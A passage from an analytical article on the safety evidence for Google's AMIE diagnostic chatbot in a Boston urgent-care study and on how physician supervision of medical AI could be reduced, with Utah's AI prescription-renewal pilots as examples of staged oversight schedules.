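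The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash weakens the evidence further, because the 3.0% limit applies to an even mix of the two models, and no clinic would use such a mix. For either model alone, the limit is 5.8%. The preprint also doesn't report which model was running when the supervisors made their three remarks. If all three came in the second half, the rate for Flash would be 6%, with a range of 1.3% to 16.5%. Even that wouldn't show that Flash was worse, because all three remarks would fall in the same half of the study 25% of the time by chance.

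When the team resumed recruitment after ten patients in the pilot, the absence of stops was weak evidence because the true stop rate could have been as high as 26%. The transcripts were much better evidence.

Counting all 114 chats that patients started would lower the overall limit to 2.6%. That figure is slightly too low, because some of these chats broke off for technical reasons before AMIE had much opportunity to make a mistake.

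The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Seven physicians watched the chats, and if one of them was unwilling to interrupt under almost any circumstances, as might have been the case, that physician's chats would add almost nothing to the evidence. If the seven had shared the 100 chats evenly, excluding that physician's would leave about 86 and raise the limit to 3.4%.

### How many conversations would be enough

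To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations with no events. The Boston team took roughly eight months to complete 100, so at that pace a study of 3,000 would take about 20 years. A larger group of hospitals could finish it much sooner, but would need a physician for every chat.

If one event occurred, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 conversations. That target is not especially strict, because a service that held a million conversations a year could still have 1,000 events. Ruling out the hypothetical rate of 1 in 4,000 from the unasked-question example would take about 12,000 conversations with no events.

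Knowing how often human clinicians need correcting would also help. A senior physician watching 100 residents take a history might well have spoken up more than three times, or more than six. Without such a comparison, the remarks show that AMIE sometimes needed help, but not that it needed more help than a person would.

Such a comparison would need far more patients than the Boston study had. If supervisors corrected 3% of one group's interviews and 6% of the other's, researchers would need about 750 interviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to keep supervisors from knowing whether a person or a chatbot was asking the questions, because a physician might be quicker to correct a chatbot. A text chat could hide who was asking, though patients would have to agree to it.

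### If supervisors miss some events

The limits so far assume that supervisors recognize every event that meets a criterion. If they catch only a share s of these events, the recorded rate is s times the true rate, so the limit must be divided by s. If they catch 60%, the limit rises from 3.0% to about 4.9%.

Nobody measured this share in Boston, but 60% is plausible because physicians edited roughly that share of the faulty draft replies in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. Editing a draft doesn't always fix its error, so the table also includes 30%.

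| Share of events that supervisors catch | Highest compatible rate after 100 chats without a stop | Chats without a stop needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | About 3,000 |
| 90% | 3.3% | About 3,300 |
| 60% | 4.9% | About 5,000 |
| 30% | 9.8% | About 10,000 |

Missed events also matter to the patients in the study. If the true rate were 4.9% and supervisors missed 40% of events, about 2% of patients would have had an event that the physician watching their whole chat did not stop.

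The adjustment treats missed events as random, which they probably aren't. If supervisors caught every dangerous statement but never noticed a dangerous omission, the limit for statements would stay at 3.0%, but zero stops would set no limit for omissions, however many patients the study enrolled. The first remark shows that at least one supervisor noticed a gap in AMIE's questions, so this extreme case can't be quite right. But one catch doesn't show how many gaps went unnoticed.

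### Other signs of harm in the study

The study collected several kinds of evidence that did not depend on a supervisor reacting in time. The most systematic came from the panel of physicians who compared AMIE's management plans with the doctors' own. They rated two of AMIE's 98 plans unfavorably for safety and none of the doctors' plans, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A difference of two unsafe plans to none could hardly have been statistically significant. If AMIE and the doctors were equally likely to produce an unsafe plan, two unsafe plans would both come from the same side half the time. The researchers tested five aspects of quality, so they used a stricter threshold for significance. In a simple comparison of safe and unsafe plans, with none unsafe from the doctors, AMIE would have needed at least eight unsafe plans for the difference to be significant. The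 researchers used a test that draws on the full five-point ratings and is more sensitive to small differences, but the result doesn't show that the plans were equally safe. Two unsafe plans in 98 are consistent with a true rate for AMIE anywhere from 0.2% to about 7%.

Three evaluators rated each plan, and the analysis used the median rating, which could also have hidden a dangerous plan. If two evaluators considered a plan safe and the third saw that it would cause a serious drug interaction, the plan would still be rated safe. A median is sensible for measuring general quality because it reduces the influence of one harsh or lenient rater. For safety, the lowest rating would also be worth reporting, since a physician who objects alone may have noticed a problem the others missed.

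The evaluators were not supposed to know which plans came from AMIE. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers describe the blinding as robust, but these figures suggest that evaluators could often tell. An evaluator with a strong opinion about medical AI could therefore have rated AMIE's plans more harshly or more kindly. In any case, patients and doctors never saw the plans, so an unsafe one could not have harmed anyone in this study.

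The doctors who saw the patients afterwards assessed possible harm more directly. In the 44 surveys from doctors who had looked at AMIE's material, they rated using it to prepare for the visit as "harmless" in 25 cases, "somewhat harmless" in five, neutral in 13 and "somewhat harmful" in one. In that one case, the patient had become anxious after AMIE mentioned cancer. None chose "very harmful".

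One case in 44 is compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 12%, and more than half of the visits had no rating. In addition, the question was about preparing for the appointment, so a doctor could have answered it by thinking of their own preparation and overlooked an effect on the patient.

Still, that single rating means at least one patient may have been mildly harmed even though there were no safety stops. The patient may have hidden their fear during the chat or become anxious only afterwards.

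Other doctors thought AMIE had made patients calmer. In interviews with the team, the ten who had seen the most study patients described them as less anxious and better prepared than patients who had looked up their symptoms with other online tools. Both observations can be true, since a list of likely causes may reassure someone with a sore knee and frighten someone with a lump. An average over all patients would hide any who were frightened.

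The team also interviewed 20 patients, who mostly praised AMIE but doubted its ability to handle complex or high-risk problems. Several wanted clear limits on its use, such as restricting it to primary care questions and keeping it out of emergencies. The researchers had planned to interview patients after the appointment, but so many dropped out that the interviews were moved to just after the chat. Patients interviewed then couldn't report worry that developed overnight or advice that later turned out to be wrong.

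The researchers found no harm in the records of the two patients who missed their appointments. These patients matter because they went without the examination that served as a second check for everyone else. But with only two patients, the upper confidence limit for the rate of harm is 78%, so the finding, though reassuring about them, is almost useless as evidence about anyone else.

### How the researchers and outside experts read the result

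The Boston researchers conclude that AMIE was "feasible and conversationally safe" in a setting with real-time human oversight. They don't define "conversationally safe", but the study supports the claim if it means that no chat met a stopping criterion in the supervisor's judgment. They also make the stronger claim that the study "establishes" that such conversations before urgent-care visits are safe. The results don't justify "establishes", because the true rate of safety stops could be as high as 3.0%, or higher if supervisors missed any.

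The AMIE researchers also consider 100 patients enough to measure their main outcomes of safety and feasibility. That is fair for the registered outcome, the number and type of chats that supervisors terminated, because stops can be counted in a study of any size. But a clinic deciding whether to use AMIE would care more about how often a rare harm occurs, and 100 patients are too few to measure that.

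The researchers say their result is consistent with the low intervention rates of earlier trials, including Therabot's. Therabot is an odd example of a low rate, since its staff made about one contact for every four users.

The researchers call the results initial, acknowledge that the study had only one hospital and no comparison group, and want larger trials with close human involvement. Schaekermann announced the Lancet paper for Google with a headline that instead emphasized AI improving relationships between patients and physicians. Interviews with the doctors lend that idea some support, but the study did not compare these relationships with those of patients who had not used AMIE.

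Few outsiders have commented on the Boston study itself. Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs objects that it can't show how safe AMIE would be without close supervision, which is the problem of the unobserved H₀. Yesil accepts that the study demonstrates safe history-taking "under strict physician oversight", but not that AMIE can make decisions on its own or is clinically equivalent to a doctor. He expects such tools to enter clinics as intake assistants.

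Experts have said more about related systems. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, commented in Pulse on the test in which ChatGPT Health undertriaged about half of the emergencies. He said such tools were not yet reliable enough to guide decisions about urgent care and warned that they could give patients false reassurance. His concern applies only indirectly to AMIE, which is a different system, but two of the three remarks in Boston were on a closely related subject.

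Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on a study of how the public uses language models for medical advice, said more bluntly that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The February announcement that quotes her (University of Oxford, 2026) also calls for language models to be tested in the real world before deployment, as new medicines are. The Boston study is a first step of that kind, but a drug trial of 100 people would normally come early, and larger trials would follow before anyone could sell the drug.

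Both comments come from studies of earlier models, and AI systems have improved quickly since. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, gave a more favorable view in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. Commenting on newer research that included AMIE's management of simulated patients, he said the most advanced systems can match or even surpass doctors at specific tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests.

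His assessment is compatible with the warnings from Majeed and Payne. A system can diagnose better than most doctors on average and still give dangerous advice once in 200 conversations. In a study of 100 patients, even supervisors who missed nothing would more likely than not see no such advice.

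## Reducing supervision in steps

A chatbot meant to relieve a physician shortage can't depend on a physician supervising every chat indefinitely. Clinics can reduce supervision gradually, but at each step clinicians lose the chance to notice certain problems.

### What constant supervision costs

Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision "resource intensive", and their paper opens with the worldwide shortage of primary care physicians. The PreA trial in China allows a rough comparison. Specialist consultations there were about 1.3 minutes shorter when patients had used the chatbot first. If a physician had spent 20 minutes watching each chat and debriefing the patient, supervision would have taken almost 16 times as much time as the chatbot saved.

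Appointments in Boston are longer than those in the Chinese trial, so a good history might save more time there, but it would have to save 20 minutes for the clinic to break even. Reading a finished transcript is quicker, but if it took five minutes, reading more than about one in four would use up a saving of 1.3 minutes per appointment.

During a study, the time physicians spend watching chats is worthwhile because the team learns what goes wrong. A chatbot can also have benefits besides saving physicians time, such as better-prepared patients. But if a physician always has to watch it, it will make the physician shortage worse.

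### Four ways to watch less

The smallest step is to have one physician supervise several chats at once. Suppose each chat lasts 30 minutes and ends with a five-minute debrief, and one physician handles four chats with staggered starts. During each chat, the physician spends 15 minutes debriefing the other three patients, so the chat is unsupervised half the time. For the other half, the physician has to read four chats at once. Omissions would probably be the first errors missed, because a supervisor has to follow the whole interview to notice that the chatbot left out a question.

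In the next step, a clinician joins only when software raises an alarm. Clinicians then no longer see problems the software wasn't built to detect, including most of the agent's own mistakes. For example, a detector of urgent symptoms would not be expected to flag AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

A physician can instead read every transcript afterwards. This may catch more omissions than live supervision, since the physician can go back and check, but it comes too late for emergencies. A physician who reads a 9 a.m. transcript at 6 p.m. can still stop a patient from taking the wrong tablets for a month, but would reach a patient with a stroke nine hours late.

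In the last step before review ends, reviewers read only a random sample of chats. Review then doesn't protect most patients individually, because nobody reads their chats. The sample can still reveal a recurring fault, which the team can fix for later patients.

These arrangements work better together. A clinic that relies on alarms should also review a sample of the chats that didn't trigger one, because otherwise it won't learn how many emergencies the detector misses.

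A team can also test lighter supervision before depending on it, while physicians still watch every chat. Suppose a detector runs silently during 1,000 chats. If physicians step in during 30 of them and the detector flags only 12 of those 30, relying on its alarms alone would have lost 18 interventions.

### What a random sample can find

If a share p of cases contains a harmful error and a physician reviews n cases chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided the physician recognizes every error. The table uses an error rate of 1%. Its last column assumes the physician recognizes only 60% of harmful errors, so it uses 0.6% for p.

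| Cases reviewed | Chance of finding a harmful error | Chance if the physician recognizes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 50 | 39% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% |
| 300 | 95% | 84% |
| 500 | 99% | 95% |

The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage sampled. With a 5% sample, a service with 10,000 cases a month would review 500 and almost certainly find the problem, while a service with 200 would review ten and probably miss it.

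Even the large service would leave most affected patients without help. At a 1% error rate, its 10,000 cases would include 100 harmful errors. The reviewers would see about five of them, and the other 95 or so patients would not be contacted unless the reviewers noticed a pattern and searched for similar cases.

A purely random sample also contains few chats about the most dangerous complaints. About 3% of the Boston clinic's urgent-care visits involved chest pain or palpitations, so a sample of 50 chats would include one or two. Reviewers would do better to read every chat about chest pain and only a sample of those about sore throats.

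### Utah's written schedules

Utah has published some of the clearest plans for withdrawing supervision, although they cover prescriptions and not diagnostic interviews like AMIE's. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time. Three of its pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, let AI renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's covers nearly 200 common medicines, while Legion Health's is limited to psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

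| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients (the state later changed this) | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

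The Doctronic schedule comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The AI checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and also refer it to a physician.

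The original schedule required too few physician reviews for such a long list of medicines. If 250 patients had one prescription each, spread evenly across the list, physicians would have approved little more than one renewal per medicine before the AI moved to the next stage. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

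Much still depends on how the state groups the medicines. The agreement's list of medicines puts low-risk aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. If the groups follow those classes, most of the 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin, and the blood thinners would move to the next step with it.

### What the agreement rates measure

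The Doctronic agreement tracks how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum. Physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

The first threshold separates good systems from slightly worse ones fairly well. An AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, compared with about 13% for one with a true rate of 97%. But the threshold counts all disagreements equally, so an AI with four dangerous renewals would pass while one with five unnecessary refusals would fail.

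Doctronic's early results depend heavily on how they are counted. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing physicians agreed with the AI's recommendations in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review. Neither agreement rate would have met Legion's 98% threshold.

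The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that cases in which the physician and the AI disagreed received a second review. Nobody re-examined the cases in which they agreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, and it could not catch a physician who wrongly accepted the AI's recommendation. A fairer check would also re-examine some cases of agreement and have physicians make their own decision before seeing the AI's.

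*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the AI generally erred on the side of caution. If two careful physicians agree on only about 91% of cases, a threshold of 98% agreement is hard to reach honestly, though a company could still reach it with reviewers who tend to defer to the AI.

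Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the early data and that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". Physicians were still approving every prescription then, so the lack of serious incidents couldn't show what would happen once they stopped. Yesil similarly argues that agreement in a retrospective review doesn't prove that automated refills prevent harm over time.

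### Going back to closer supervision

The Doctronic agreement describes how supervision loosens but has no rule for tightening it again. If physicians began to disagree with the AI more often in the sampling phase, nothing in the schedule would automatically restore approval before issue. According to the state's published answers, a pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, but this has no effect on a pilot already in the last stage.

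Utah can also require the company to submit a plan for fixing a problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. But officials would have to decide under pressure how bad the results must get before they use these powers, when they could have settled that beforehand.

The safety protocol may also be harder to change in the newer pilot. The Doctronic agreement lets the office's director amend the protocol in writing, although another clause requires both parties to sign any change to the agreement itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires all parties to sign any amendment to the protocol. The state might therefore need Nolla's consent to restore closer review, though it could threaten to end the pilot instead.

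A written rule for restoring review could be simple. Suppose a service tolerates harmful errors in 1% of cases, reviews 50 random cases a week, and goes back to approving every case if it finds two harmful errors in one week's sample. If the true rate were 1%, the rule would restore full review unnecessarily in about 9% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, each week's sample would have a 72% chance of triggering the rule.

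Pooling four weeks of data makes the rule more reliable but slower. With 200 cases and a limit of five harmful errors, the chance of an unnecessary return to full review is about 5%, and the chance of detecting a 5% error rate is 97%. A single very serious error should trigger the return by itself.

The service should also return to an earlier stage when it adopts a new underlying model. The Doctronic agreement calls for the company to keep improving its AI during the pilot, including by training it on clinical outcomes, but doesn't restart the count of reviewed cases after a change.

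### Why acne and refills are easier to hand over

A prescription renewal starts from a decision a clinician has already made. Doctronic's AI can't start a medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances, so it chooses between continuing the treatment and asking a physician. N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), didn't consider the task necessarily risky or impressive.

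Nolla's AI has more freedom because it diagnoses patients and starts treatment. But the state allows it to treat only mild acne, with a short list of medicines applied to the skin. It could still mistake another skin condition for acne, though prescribing the wrong cream is usually easier to correct than missing a heart attack.

AMIE has no such limits on what a patient might have. After 100 acne patients, Nolla's physicians have reviewed the same task 100 times. The Boston supervisors also watched 100 completed chats, but only three of the patients whose results the researchers analyzed had a diagnosis related to chest pain or palpitations. At that rate, physicians would have to supervise about 8,000 of a diagnostic agent's chats to review 250 cases of this type.

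A diagnostic service could therefore loosen supervision for one complaint at a time, as Doctronic now does for groups of medicines. Clinicians might review sore throat chats afterwards while still supervising chest pain chats live. This is difficult because the agent has to identify which group a patient belongs to. Two Boston patients wanted help with a different problem from the one they had booked for, and a man who reports heartburn may have a heart problem. The service would need a rule that returned such patients to live supervision as soon as the chat suggested a different problem.

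### When to loosen supervision

Brodeur and colleagues expect further studies under physician oversight to show which cases AI could manage with a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A physician in the loop takes part in each case, while one on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary. This is a reasonable plan if the studies report results for each type of case. An overall success rate could make supervision look unnecessary for chest pain because the system did well with sore throats.

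Brodeur and colleagues also cite a proposal by Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) that draws on how nurse practitioners are supervised. These are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. In many US states, they begin under a physician's supervision and may later practice independently. At the Boston clinic, nurse practitioners see patients without direct oversight from a senior physician, while residents need one to oversee their plans.

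This model usefully ties independence to a defined scope of practice and a record of supervised work. Utah officials have suggested something similar for AI, including a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. But a good record is weaker evidence for an AI than for a nurse, because a company can replace the AI's model overnight, while a nurse who has done well with 1,000 patients brings the same training and judgment to the next one. A fault in an AI can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas one nurse's bad habit affects only that nurse's patients.

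Physicians' organizations are more skeptical. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. They said the state had potentially put citizens at risk by not consulting the board beforehand, News From The States reported.

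The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason at the time, but it won't apply once the AI can send renewals straight to pharmacists. The board's objection to how the state approved the pilot has had some effect, since a working group of board members now meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals.

A physician's name on a prescription is also a weak substitute for supervision. Utah requires a physician's name on every AI-issued prescription, and patients keep their right to sue. But the Doctronic agreement protects physicians from certain licensing penalties if they only put their name on a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient. That physician may never look at the case during the sampling phase.

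Some of the remaining safeguards depend on patients. In the Utah renewal pilots, patients can ask for a human physician at any point, and Doctronic must track how often they do. Shekar and colleagues found in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* that people overtrust inaccurate medical advice from AI. Brodeur and colleagues cite this study to argue that patients can't be assumed to play any role in oversight. A low rate of requests for a physician could therefore mean that the AI is working well or that patients haven't noticed its mistakes.

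Patients can still report events that reviewers can't see, such as a new side effect or an ambulance trip after the chat. A service could phone a random sample of patients a week after the chat and ask what happened, without expecting them to judge the medical advice.

### The next AMIE trial

In February 2026, Google announced a larger trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026). Subject to ethics board approval, the trial would recruit consenting patients across the country and compare conversational AI with standard practice. Google has since announced the launch of a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

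The comparison group would address one of the main weaknesses of the Boston study. Schaekermann and Chen also cite "strong indications of safety" from Boston, but they don't describe who will supervise the new chats or what would end a chat or pause the trial.

Those details affect both the cost of the trial and what it can show. Watching 3,000 half-hour chats live would take 1,500 physician hours, or about 38 working weeks for one physician. If physicians reviewed the chats afterwards, the trial could enroll more patients for the same effort but would need another way to respond to emergencies in time.

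The trial could also compare types of supervision by randomly assigning patients who use the AI to either live supervision or alarms with review afterwards, starting with low-risk complaints. Researchers could then measure delayed emergency visits, uncorrected errors and physician time in each group.
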